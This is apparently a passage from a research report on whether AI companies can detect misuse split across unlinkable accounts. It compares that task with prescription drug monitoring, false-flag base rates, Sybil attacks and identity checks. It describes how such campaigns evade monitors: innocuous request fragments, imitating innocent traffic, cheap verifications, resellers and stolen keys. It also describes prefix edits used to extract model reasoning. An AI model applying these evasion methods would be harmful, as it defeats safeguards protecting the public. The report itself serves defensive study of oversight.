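The poor results of particular monitors are weaker evidence than the theorems. Four of the policies, including the adapted clustering monitor, used a small language model with about 2 billion parameters that saw only the first 400 characters of each request. Most matched benign requests opened with a long background passage, so the model almost never reached the question. A company could use a far more capable model and let it read whole requests. This would help the company recognise what people were asking for, but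 it would not show where the answers went.

The adapted TwinGate had a similar limitation, as it read less than 5 per cent of a typical request. After fixing this, the researchers still found no threshold that stopped anything while staying within both caps.

The results also depend on the caps chosen for wrongful blocks. On familiar kinds of project, allowing the monitors to block 10 per cent of matched benign requests instead of 1 per cent would have lowered the best attack success to 68 per cent. Wrongful blocks can look much rarer if a company counts them as a share of all its traffic. In one of the tests, matched benign requests made up 0.061 per cent of benign traffic, so blocking a quarter of them, as the exact inventory did, would affect about 16 in every 100,000 benign requests.

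The researchers reject this way of counting because adding unrelated traffic makes a policy look less restrictive without helping anyone it turns away. That is a fair objection to using the figure to measure accuracy. But a company might still accept turning these people away if the possible harm were grave and few people needed the help.

The assumption that accounts are perfectly unlinkable is the easiest to challenge. The actors in Anthropic's September 2026 report left many traces, such as the identical instruction in each of Alibaba's requests. After Anthropic banned the platform that served life-science researchers, the operator returned within weeks under new identities, and Anthropic recognised the operator again. New accounts can sometimes be linked, but published cases cannot show how often.

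The text of the requests may reveal who wrote them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to match pseudonymous profiles. Their system extracts identity clues from what people wrote, searches for similar profiles, and reasons about the best candidates. In one test, the researchers split each Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later profile for the system to match. An agent with internet access also identified users of the discussion site Hacker News with high precision.

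Clues of this kind would make some requests for A more likely than others to be the actor's, whereas the calculation assumes they are all equally likely. But one technical question contains far fewer clues than a long posting history. A company that linked accounts this way would also identify innocent people who had chosen to stay pseudonymous.

Khilar reached a similar limit for bulk operations. Suppose that in a share $\pi$ of weeks, some innocent group behaves exactly as the campaign would. A monitor that raises false alarms in a share $\alpha$ of weeks can then detect the campaign at most a share $\alpha/\pi$ of the time. If such a group appears every other week and the monitor may raise false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks, it can detect the campaign at most 2 per cent of the time.

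Even a small lasting difference between the campaign and innocent users changes this, because evidence builds up. The best test then needs an average of about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\delta}$$

weeks, where $\delta$ measures how much a typical week of the campaign differs from a normal one. For a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and a $\delta$ of 0.5, that is about nine weeks.

Imitating innocent users can also make misuse less effective. In Khilar's tests of campaigns to copy a model, those that escaped every detector improved the copy at most 42 per cent as much as an easily detected campaign did. This result comes from one small model and one set of mathematics problems, but it suggests that many bulk operations cannot match innocent traffic without losing much of their benefit to the operator. Reseller relays may be an exception, since the requests they pass on come from real customers.

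A campaign split into three requests doesn't give a monitor nine weeks of evidence. It also needs no filler requests to look normal if each part asks for something many people want. The worst case therefore seems more realistic for small campaigns than for large ones.

### Why another study found a better result

Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor caught about two-thirds of campaigns with few false positives. This result is consistent with the limit because the benign conversations came from general coding and web tasks and were not matched to the attacks. A monitor could do well on this test just by detecting work that resembled a hacking exercise.

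*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* measured how well each monitor's scores separated requests for the parts of a harmful project from ordinary traffic, and then from matched benign requests. It reports the results as AUCs, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Monitor | Needed parts against ordinary traffic | Actor's requests against matched benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | 0.99 | 0.49 |
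| TwinGate, repaired | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Clustering monitor, adapted | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Running summary | 0.98 | 0.53 |

For the right-hand column, the researchers removed a stock introduction that appeared in all the matched benign requests and none of the actor's. With it in place, the word-pattern classifier had scored almost 1.00, by recognising how the researchers had written the requests. (The clustering monitor's 0.50 is less meaningful than the others, because its small language model gave nearly every request the same score.)

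The same explanation applies to TwinGate's earlier success, because Sun and colleagues had tested it against general instructions.

The two studies also seem to disagree about repeated attempts. Brown and colleagues' testers were exposed by trying variations of the same request, which gathered in one cluster, whereas in the theory more attempts make protection harder. This is because the theory assumes that innocent users also try again after a wrongful block, in the same way as the actor, so a run of similar requests is not evidence of misuse. If innocent users usually give up or complain instead, a monitor can treat persistence as evidence. Neither study measured how real customers respond to a refusal.

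Which result applies better to a company depends on how many of its customers want the help that a campaign needs. In biology, many customers may want it. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such highly technical work, and that a company would need information about the account and the institution behind it.

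## Did prescription monitoring reduce harm, and what do false flags cost?

Doctor shopping fell most clearly where the law required prescribers to check the database. Evidence that monitoring reduced total overdoses is much weaker, partly because some people who lost access to prescription opioids turned to heroin or illicit fentanyl. False flags have also done harm, since a doctor who sees one may refuse to treat someone in severe pain. An AI monitor with the same error rates would probably raise far more false alarms for each true case, because misuse split across accounts is likely to be much rarer than doctor shopping.

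### Voluntary and compulsory checks

A prescription database can affect prescribing only if people check it. In the first year of Florida's voluntary PDMP, fewer than one physician in ten created a login. When New York required checks in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) cites both examples and tests whether requiring checks changed what patients obtained.

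They used a random 5 per cent sample of Medicare patients, about 950,000 people in each half-year from 2007 to 2013. In that time seventeen states started a PDMP that prescribers could ignore, and ten began to require checks in at least some circumstances. The researchers compared changes in these states with changes elsewhere, using the model

$$Y_{st}=\delta_s+\delta_t+\beta M_{st}+\varepsilon_{st}$$

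$Y_{st}$ is an outcome in state $s$ and half-year $t$, such as the share of opioid users with five or more prescribers. $M_{st}$ is 1 if the law is in force and 0 if not. The term $\delta_s$ accounts for lasting differences between states, $\delta_t$ accounts for changes that affected every state, and $\varepsilon_{st}$ is random variation. $\beta$ is then the effect of the law, provided outcomes in the states would have changed in parallel without it.

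Voluntary PDMPs had no detectable benefit. Compulsory checks did:

| Outcome in a half-year | Change under compulsory checks |
|---|---|
| Took any opioid | 2.4% fall |
| Overlapping supplies of the same opioid | 6% fall |
| Averaged more than 120 mg of morphine or equivalent a day | No change |
| Five or more prescribers | 8% fall |
| Five or more pharmacies | 16% fall |
| Four or more visits to a doctor as a new patient | 14% fall |
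| Opioid poisoning | No statistically significant change |

The laws had no effect on antidepressants or statins, so a general change in prescribing is less likely to explain the results. The effect on doctor shopping was modest. About 2.3 per cent of opioid users had five or more prescribers in a half-year, so an 8 per cent fall means roughly two fewer people per 1,000 users. Reliance on out-of-state prescribers also rose, which suggests that some patients may have crossed state borders, but that increase was only marginally significant.

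*Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) found an effect in the same direction among 23 million commercially insured patients. After states made database checks compulsory, the share of patients taking opioids fell by 0.73 percentage points. The share who used at least four doctors and four pharmacies within 90 days fell by 0.002 points, or two patients in 100,000. Opioid use rose slightly after states introduced databases without compulsory checks.

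Researchers disagree about whether voluntary databases fail. NBER's *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022) summarises research by Balestra, Liebert and colleagues on the introduction of electronic PDMPs in general. In private insurance claims, the number of patients who received an opioid fell by 13 per cent, while doses and durations stayed the same. The evidence for compulsory checks is more consistent.

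A fall in prescribing doesn't prove that doctors identified the right patients, because the time a compulsory check takes can also discourage prescribing. Rae Lynn Mitchell, writing for Texas A&M University, describes research that separated the effect of this inconvenience from the effect of the information in the database. Inconvenience accounted for most of the reduction in opioid prescribing within seven days of an emergency visit. Over a longer period, the information mattered far more, especially for patients who had taken opioids before.

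### Overdoses and the move to illicit drugs

Buchmueller and Carey found no significant reduction in poisonings, even among 41,709 patients who, before the laws changed, had used five or more prescribers in a half-year. They had good reason to expect one, because half of the people who suffered a poisoning had at some point met that threshold, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else. The researchers suggest that people misusing opioids found other ways to keep up their consumption.

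Deaths from the group of opioids that includes oxycodone and hydrocodone fell by 7 per cent after a prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) began, according to Balestra and colleagues in the Cato Institute's *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy during the Opioid Epidemic*. Deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids such as fentanyl rose by about 14 per cent, and the total did not change. Hospital admissions followed the same pattern. The researchers estimate that one person started using heroin for every six who lost access to prescription opioids.

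Other research reports larger shifts. *U of Texas Study*, a summary of work by Kim and colleagues, reports that under compulsory checks opioid prescriptions fell 6.1 per cent and heroin deaths rose 50.1 per cent. Joshi, Jent and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Laws*, analysed deaths by county from 2013 to 2020. They found that compulsory checks were associated with overdose death rates 14 per cent higher among white people, 23 per cent among Black people and 32 per cent among Hispanic people.

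Studies of younger people suggest the opposite. *State-level prescription drug monitoring program mandates and adolescent injection drug use*, which covers 1995 to 2017, associates the laws with less injecting by adolescents, a reduction that lasted at least four years. The Recovery Research Institute's *Prescription drug monitoring programs reduce opioid prescriptions and overdose for adolescents* describes a study in which heroin overdoses among adolescents and young adults fell by 17 per cent in states that adopted compulsory checks. These findings may be compatible with displacement, because people already dependent on prescription opioids may look for a substitute, but those who never become dependent have nothing to replace.

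Timing makes all of these estimates harder to trust. According to a review quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Research on Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs (PDMPs)*, early studies covered years when prescription opioids caused most overdose deaths, and later ones covered the spread of heroin and fentanyl. States were adopting compulsory checks during this spread, so researchers can easily blame the law for deaths that fentanyl would have caused anyway. Lee and colleagues, for example, also associated more overdose deaths with laws that widen access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. It is more plausible that states passed these laws because deaths were rising.

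The pattern in Australia is similar but less certain. *Prescription opioid supply‐restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications* covers Victoria from 2018 to 2022. Opioid-related emergency visits fell after database checks became compulsory, while visits related to other drugs at first rose. Australia also tightened its rules for subsidising opioids during this period, so the study cannot isolate the database's effect. When the researchers restricted the analysis to people with at least four recent opioid prescriptions, the differences from the control group were no longer statistically significant.

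Compulsory checks therefore seem to reduce doctor shopping and deaths from prescription opioids, but nobody has established that they reduce overdose deaths overall.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

Using Medicare data, Buchmueller and Carey found that compulsory checks did not impede opioid use among cancer patients, the obvious group to worry about. The share of these patients who obtained large quantities rose. The researchers suggest that doctors may prescribe more comfortably once they are sure a patient isn't misusing the drug.

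People with other kinds of chronic pain have less protection, because no diagnosis establishes their need for opioids as clearly. Balestra and colleagues found that prescriptions to long-term users fell by 12 per cent, and they warn that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal in dependent patients. *Opioid deprescribing*, a review of such policies, adds that PDMPs can strain trust between patients and doctors and leave pain undertreated. Schneberk and colleagues note that doctors have no clear guidance on what to do when they find a patient is doctor shopping. Refusing to prescribe may stigmatise the patient or push them towards more dangerous drugs.

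Uncoordinated care can produce the same record as doctor shopping. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) gives the example of a 36-year-old man with back pain who saw 17 prescribers in a year. He may go to a clinic with rotating staff, or rely on emergency departments because he can't get an appointment elsewhere.

### The dispute over NarxCare

Bamboo Health's NarxCare software summarises PDMP records for doctors and pharmacists. More than 20 US states use it. It also gives patients Narx Scores, which rank their use of opioids, sedatives and stimulants against that of other patients in the state's database.

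To calculate the opioid score, the software takes five measures: prescribers, pharmacies, opioid dose, sedative dose and overlapping prescriptions. It ranks the patient from 0 to 99 on each over four periods, from 60 days to two years, and averages the four ranks. Dose counts three times and overlaps count twice. In Bamboo Health's example the averages are 77, 61, 84, 0 and 57, so the weighted average is

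$$\frac{77+61+3(84)+0+2(57)}{8}=63$$

The patient has two active opioid prescriptions, and the software adds that number as a final digit to make 632.

Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program clinical opioid risk metric*, compared this score with a World Health Organization questionnaire about drug use. They recruited people collecting opioids at 19 pharmacies. The score did only fairly well, with an AUC of 0.70. It rated 17.2 per cent of participants as moderate or high risk when the questionnaire rated them as low risk. They made up about a third of everyone the questionnaire rated low, and they reported more disability, worse health and more severe pain. The researchers still consider the score a useful first screen, arguing that someone flagged for uncontrolled pain also needs attention. That is reasonable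 only if the flag leads to better pain treatment rather than a refusal.

NarxCare also calculates an Overdose Risk Score from 0 to 999. Bamboo Health trained it on about 5,000 people who had died of unintentional overdoses and about 500,000 patients who had not, and later tested it in a second state. The last column below shows precision recalculated from the actual numbers of deaths and survivors in each dataset.

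| Data | Recall | False positive rate | Precision reported | Precision at the dataset's own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original state, 2013–2016 | 57% | 19% | 75% | About 3% |
| Second state, 2017–2023 | 63% | 59% | 52% | About 1% |

The reported precision matches what these error rates would give if half of the patients had died. Almost none of a doctor's patients are about to die of an overdose, so the last column is closer to what a flag means in practice. The score performed poorly in the second state, where it flagged 63 per cent of the patients who died and 59 per cent of those who did not.

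Bamboo Health attributes some of the change to the drug supply, since illicit opioids do not appear in a PDMP. Another cause is that the score counts buprenorphine as part of the opioid dose, so getting treatment for addiction can raise a patient's apparent risk. The company was already encouraging users to move to a new version of the score with different variables and weights.

Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*, tried to rebuild the risk score from its published description, using California's PDMP and a national set of insurance claims. Their models' precision ranged from 1 to 32 per cent, far below the reported 75. They suggest that undisclosed data or processing steps might explain the gap, but acknowledge that they were predicting different outcomes.

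This may be mostly because those outcomes are rare. About 1 per cent of the Californian patients and 11 per cent of the insured patients had the outcome. With the recall and false positive rate that Bamboo Health reported for the original state, precision would be about 3 per cent in the first group and 27 per cent in the second.

McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, arguing that nobody had tested whether the risk score improved patients' health. They also found that marketing material presented the score as a way of raising awareness, which contradicted user guides that recommended particular actions for particular scores. They contrast the score with STORM, a tool that the US Veterans Health Administration uses for its own patients. STORM's developers tested it on more than 1.1 million veterans,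 and later evaluations used randomised designs to measure its effect on health. STORM has flaws too, including worse predictions for women and for older and non-white veterans.

Bamboo Health replies in its *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* that the score does not predict whether a patient will overdose, that clinicians make the decisions, and that no score should be the sole reason to refuse a drug. But its 2023 document describes the score as an indicator of the "likelihood of an unintentional overdose death", which most doctors would understand as a prediction. The company also says in the FAQ that the analytics do not use race, ethnicity, insurance status or method of payment, but leaving out race doesn't rule out unequal error rates. The US Food and Drug Administration has not settled the matter. It rejected on procedural grounds a 2023 petition to remove NarxCare from the market,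 according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*.

### Why rare cases make most flags wrong

Most flags can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low. *External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model* (Hooker, Rossom and colleagues, 2026) tested a score built into a widely used medical-records system on 704,764 primary care patients. The score flagged only 0.35 per cent of those who had neither an overdose nor a new diagnosis of opioid use disorder in the following year. But because only 0.3 per cent of patients had either, 93 per cent of the flags were wrong. The score also missed 2,177 of the 2,362 true cases.

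If $p$ is the share of true cases in the population, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to a million patients and a million AI accounts, with 80 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate assumed for both. For patients it uses McDonald and Carlson's estimate that 0.7 per cent were probably doctor shopping. The prevalence of split campaigns is purely an assumption, so the table shows three possibilities, with 100 accounts in a million as the main one.

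| One million | True cases | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,000 | 5,600 | 9,930 | 36% |
| AI accounts | 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| AI accounts (main assumption) | 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| AI accounts | 10 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

Under the main assumption, the AI monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.014 per cent, or one innocent account in 7,000, to be right as often as the patient monitor. If an investigator spent half an hour on each flag, finding each guilty account would take about 63 hours.

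A model can have high overall accuracy even when most of its flags are wrong. In *Outcome class imbalance and rare events*, Cartus, Samuels and colleagues (2023) simulated overdose predictions in which a model flagged the riskiest 1 per cent of patients. As overdoses went from half of all cases to about one in 1,000, the share of flags that were correct fell from 99 to 14 per cent. Overall accuracy still rose to 99 per cent, because the model was right about the many patients who did not overdose.

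A second check helps if it relies on different evidence. Suppose an AI company applies another test, with the same error rates, to the 10,079 accounts flagged under the main assumption. If the two tests make independent mistakes, 64 guilty accounts and about 100 innocent ones remain flagged, so 39 per cent of those flags are correct. The share of guilty accounts caught drops to 64 per cent. The mistakes would probably overlap, since both tests could flag a professional security tester on a shared office network.

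### Appeals

A flagged patient can ask the state for a copy of their PDMP record and have errors corrected. Bamboo Health says that patients who think a doctor has wrongly refused them can also contact the PDMP's administrator or the state medical board. Patients cannot view NarxCare themselves. Correcting errors helps a patient whose record includes someone else's prescriptions, but it does nothing for the man with 17 prescribers if he really did see all 17, because his record is accurate even though the suspicion is wrong.

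A banned AI user's main recourse is to appeal to the company that imposed the ban. The user may have little to correct, because an account cluster is an inference that accounts are linked, not a list of events the user would recognise. A full explanation would also show real offenders which evidence gave them away. A reviewer who was not involved in the original decision, and who can see whether an IP address belongs to a university or a mobile network, could catch some cases where separate users were wrongly grouped, without the company publishing its method.

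In both fields, an innocent person's reaction to a refusal or ban can make them look more suspicious. A patient whose doctor refuses to prescribe may find another who will, which adds a prescriber to the patient's record. A banned user may open a new account, which looks like an attempt to evade the ban.

A false flag usually does more harm in medicine, where it can leave a patient in withdrawal or with untreated pain, than in AI, where many banned users can switch to another company. But a ban could halt a business whose software depends on one company's model, and a false accusation of planning an attack would be serious for anyone if the company reported it to the police.

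### Checking whether the flags were right

Hospitals treat overdoses and coroners record deaths whether or not a PDMP flagged the patient, so medicine has outcomes that do not depend on the monitor. Diagnoses are less independent, because a doctor who has seen a high score may be quicker to diagnose addiction. Overdoses are also only loosely tied to doctor shopping. *Doctor shopping among chronic noncancer pain patients treated with opioids* found that doctor shoppers in Quebec were five times as likely to overdose as other patients, but that most overdoses involved no doctor shopping.

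AI companies mostly have to check their flags against bans and investigations, which often begin with those flags. Suppose there are 100 misuse campaigns split across accounts, a monitor finds 40, and investigators confirm all 40. If the company then uses those 40 as its list of known cases, the monitor's recall appears to be 100 per cent when it is actually 40 per cent. Counting successful appeals similarly underestimates false flags, because an innocent user who doesn't appeal stays on the list as a confirmed offender.

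Acting on a flag also makes it harder to tell whether the flag was right. If a doctor stops prescribing and the patient never overdoses, the flag may have prevented a death or may have been wrong. Likewise, a company that closes three accounts after two requests never learns whether their owner would have asked for the third part. A blind review of randomly chosen accounts could measure the false positive rate but not recall, because under the main assumption a sample of 10,000 would contain on average only one account from a split campaign. To measure recall, the company would need to plant test campaigns.

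## Can costlier accounts and shared records supply the missing identity?

AI companies can make extra accounts more expensive and ask customers to prove who they are. Higher costs mostly deter operations that need thousands of accounts, since an actor who needs three can usually afford them. An identity check helps link accounts only if the company also notices when the same person passes it twice. Companies could link more accounts by sharing records, as states do with their PDMPs, but a record of what people ask an AI system reveals far more than a record of what they collect from a pharmacy.

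### What another identity costs

A patient who wants another prescriber has to get an appointment, travel to it, be examined and pay, then visit a pharmacy that may ask for identification. Opening another AI account may take only an email address, a phone number or a payment card.

Many online services text a code to each new customer to confirm that the account is genuine, and people who want fake accounts can pay to get past this check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced a daily index of the price of one verification, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the United States, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attributed the high prices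 in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID.

An extra identity of this kind therefore costs between about ten cents and a few dollars. The table shows two of the averages multiplied by the number of accounts in a minimal split campaign, in the fake-news operation in Bangladesh and in Moonshot's relay.

| Accounts | At the US average | At the Japanese average |
|---|---|---|
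| 3 | $0.78 | $14.79 |
| 29 | $7.54 | $143 |
| 5,380 | About $1,400 | About $26,500 |

These figures are rough because the averages cover online services in general, and an AI company may ask for more than a phone number. Verifications also sometimes fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one big supplier and more than 90 per cent with another. Even at 21 per cent, a buyer who paid for every failure would spend about $1.24 per working account at the US average price. Rules that raised American prices to the Japanese level would add about $25,000 to the cost of an operation as large as Moonshot's, and $14 to that of a campaign with three accounts.

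Extra accounts are also common. Bakouch, in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, reports that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies using the payment processor Stripe have links to multi-account abuse, in which one person opens several accounts to reuse offers or spread out the use of stolen cards. Every's interview *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent-native World* gives a lower figure of about 7 per cent. The definitions may differ, and Stripe has a reason to emphasise the problem because it sells a product that blocks these sign-ups.

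Most of these people probably just want free computing. Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe blocked more than 550,000 suspicious free trials at four AI businesses in two months, which Stripe estimates saved $4.4 million in computing costs. That is about $8 per trial, many times the price of a phone verification. Fortune (2026) describes a Stripe client that turned 1 in 25 potential customers into paying ones before it blocked fraudulent accounts, and 1 in 3 afterwards. If the number of paying customers stayed the same, about 92 per cent of the potential customers who hadn't paid were fraudulent or disappeared for other reasons.

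For a misuse monitor, this makes several accounts with one owner weak evidence of a split campaign. At Stripe's lower figure, a million sign-ups would include 70,000 from multi-account abusers. If 100 of the million belonged to split campaigns, and all 100 were among the 70,000, only one in 700 of those 70,000 would be part of a campaign.

### Why cheap identities defeat a count

A system that counts identities assumes that each one belongs to a different person or machine. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard it is to ensure this. In the paper's model, a computer deals with strangers over a network and must check that none of them is posing as several. Without a trusted authority to vouch for them, the computer can only set a test that one party could not pass twice, such as a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. The paper gives four short proofs of how such tests fail.

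The first concerns unequal resources. A test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with more resources can pass it several times:

$$g=\frac{r_f}{r_M}$$

Here $g$ is the number of identities the attacker can present, $r_f$ is the attacker's resources and $r_M$ is the resources of the weakest participant. An account fee works the same way. If a company sets the fee at $10 to keep customers who can afford no more, an actor with $30 can open three accounts.

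The second proof shows that if the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources to present any number of identities. Medical visits have the same weakness. A patient can be in only one waiting room at a time but can go to another the next day, so the effort of each visit slows a doctor shopper down but doesn't cap the number of visits. The PDMP needs the patient's name to connect them.

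The other two proofs deal with vouching. If a newcomer needs $q$ existing members to vouch for them, an attacker who controls $q$ members can admit any number of false identities. An AI company that lets a business customer add its own users is in a similar position, with $q = 1$. And if members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest attacker can present a different identity to each group of $q$ members. With twelve honest members and three needed to vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can get four identities accepted.

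Douceur's result applies to systems with no central authority, and an AI company can act as that authority or hire one. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, but notes that Douceur offered no way to ensure that each party gets only one certificate. In practice that takes a manual or in-person check, which can be slow and expensive, and the authority must also find and cancel stolen identities. Pharmacy staff, who already see the patient in person, do much of this work for PDMPs.

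### Identity checks after a suspicion

Anthropic asks some customers to prove their identity after it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country where it does not offer Claude. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it bans accounts that fail the check. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or similar government document, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them, for example when it reviews an appeal, but says it does not copy them.

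The scope of the check is not entirely clear. In June, a spokesperson said it applied to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). Anthropic's own page also mentions access to certain capabilities and routine checks.

Somebody flagged by mistake is usually better off showing a passport than losing the account. In the earlier calculation, with 100 guilty accounts in a million, an identity check would let many of the 9,999 innocent users flagged by the monitor keep their accounts. But the provider would have to ask all 9,999 for documents to reach 80 guilty accounts.

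The larger problem is that a campaign split across many accounts may never trigger the identity check. If each account looks ordinary, the company has no reason to ask any account holder for identification.

Verifying a customer's identity also doesn't show whether they have other accounts. To add up a customer's requests across accounts, as a PDMP adds up a patient's prescriptions, an AI company would have to compare each newly verified person with everyone it had already verified. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who a customer is, and does not say whether it makes this comparison.

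An identity check can also exclude the wrong people. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they lost their accounts after verifying their identity. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, the check penalised people for their citizenship, although the company's restriction is based on location.

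Checking everyone Anthropic bans would be a huge task. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11 per cent of those appealed. The number of appeals was only 3.5 per cent of the number of bans, which suggests that many owners did not think their accounts worth defending, though some may not have known how to appeal.

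### Verified access to high-risk help

A company can instead require identification before giving its most sensitive help. OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published that April, announced an expansion to thousands of individual security workers and hundreds of teams. Members can use models that refuse less security work, and the highest tiers get a model trained specifically for that work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

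Misuse has since become more dangerous. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI takes a similar approach to biology, giving vetted developers and US government partners access to a specialised model (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a later version, lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards.

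Many projects fail without one essential part, so a company can require verified access for that part alone. In the earlier example, a monitor that could not link accounts had to refuse all 50 innocent people who wanted part C. With verified access, the company can help those 50 after checking their identification, while the 1,400 who want A or B can stay anonymous. If someone later carries out the project, investigators have a short list of people who received C.

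Verifying customers before helping with a sensitive part of a project only works if the company knows which part to restrict and ordinary models don't already supply it. It doesn't prevent misuse that consists entirely of popular, innocuous parts. A verified customer may also have bad intentions, since a passport and a job in computer security don't show what someone plans to do.

Somebody could also steal a verified account. Since 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's cyber programme have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey keeps the login secret on a physical device, so a thief can't simply copy it like a password. Members who don't use one go back to the standard level of access.

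### Limits on new accounts and records of old requests

Some restrictions apply only while an account is new. With its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning. Attackers often make such edits to get the model to reveal that reasoning. The rule makes each new account less useful to an actor, though it doesn't limit how many they can open.

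A company could apply the same idea to high-risk help by making new customers wait for it. In the simulations of unlinkable accounts, blocking the first request from each unfamiliar account gave protection while disrupting innocent users very little, provided they were regulars. A real waiting period would be less effective, because an actor who plans ahead can wait too. It would mainly burden honest newcomers with urgent work, such as a security team that has just discovered a break-in.

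A cross-account monitor also needs a history of requests to search. Some business customers use AI under "zero data retention", which means the AI company does not keep their requests. OpenAI warns that it may limit this arrangement for its more permissive cyber models. It has the same concern about customers who use its models through another company's platform, where it may know less about the user and the purpose of the request.

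These customers often have good reasons to avoid leaving a record, such as protecting medical files or unreleased products. As a compromise, an AI company could delete the text and keep a short note of the kind of help the AI gave. A PDMP does something similar by storing the drug, quantity and date but not the conversation with the doctor. Isak and Dressman's inventory of parts would fit this approach well, because it needs only a row of ones and zeros for each session. But if the company later discovered a new kind of harmful project, it could not search old requests for the project's parts, because it would have deleted those requests.

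### Proving uniqueness without a name

The company doesn't need to know anyone's name to link accounts. The pharmacy records that McDonald and Carlson used had encrypted names and addresses, but an algorithm could still group most of a patient's prescriptions. An anonymous credential applies the same principle to account registration and protects the user much better.

It works in three steps:

1. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, checks that a person is real and has no credential yet. It then certifies a secret key, $k$, on the person's device without learning the key.
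2. When the person signs up with AI company $v$, the device calculates a tag, $t_v=F_k(v)$. The function $F$ always gives the same tag for the same key and company, but the tag looks random to anyone without the key.
3. The device sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that convinces the company that the tag comes from a certified key without revealing the key or the person's name.

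Someone who opens a second account with the same company produces the same tag, so the company can refuse the account or combine the two histories. At a different company, $w$, the person's tag is $F_k(w)$, and the two companies cannot tell that it belongs to the same customer. This protects people from being tracked across services, but it also hides a campaign split between companies. If the companies agreed to use one common value in place of $v$ and $w$, they could link every customer they shared, including innocent ones.

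The credential is only as reliable as the issuer's first check, so it still depends on the authority that Douceur said was necessary. If issuers don't compare records, one person may get a credential from each. People can also lend or sell their credentials. If the actor is an organisation, three employees can each honestly obtain a credential and work on the same project. The checks Anthropic and OpenAI describe rely on government ID instead of anonymous credentials.

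### Stolen credentials and resellers

An identity check confirms who registered an account, but someone else may be using it. According to Anthropic, reseller relays often use access keys stolen from legitimate companies. In one series of break-ins, attackers used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the account holder had been asked for identification, a real business would have supplied genuine documents. Catching the misuse would have required noticing that the account's behaviour had changed.

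A registered business can also hide who controls it, and finding out may take an investigation. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. The relay offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic concludes that MiniMax probably built it to collect exchanges for training.

Okta, which sells login software, found several services reselling access to AI models, including one with 881 registered users. A reseller can hide its customers' network addresses from the AI company, and some resellers charge much less than the official price. Those resellers' customers may therefore pay less for another identity than for an account opened honestly, however expensive the AI company makes registration.

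Okta recommends using passkeys at sign-up and replacing permanent access keys with ones that expire quickly. A reseller would then have more trouble collecting and sharing keys in bulk. Okta had not seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracked, which is encouraging, but few attackers have had a reason to use them where services don't require them. Okta also concedes that passkeys will not stop a determined person from opening an account. AI companies could require authorised resellers to attach a stable code to each customer's requests so that a monitor could tell customers apart, but unauthorised resellers would have no reason to comply.

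### Sharing records between companies
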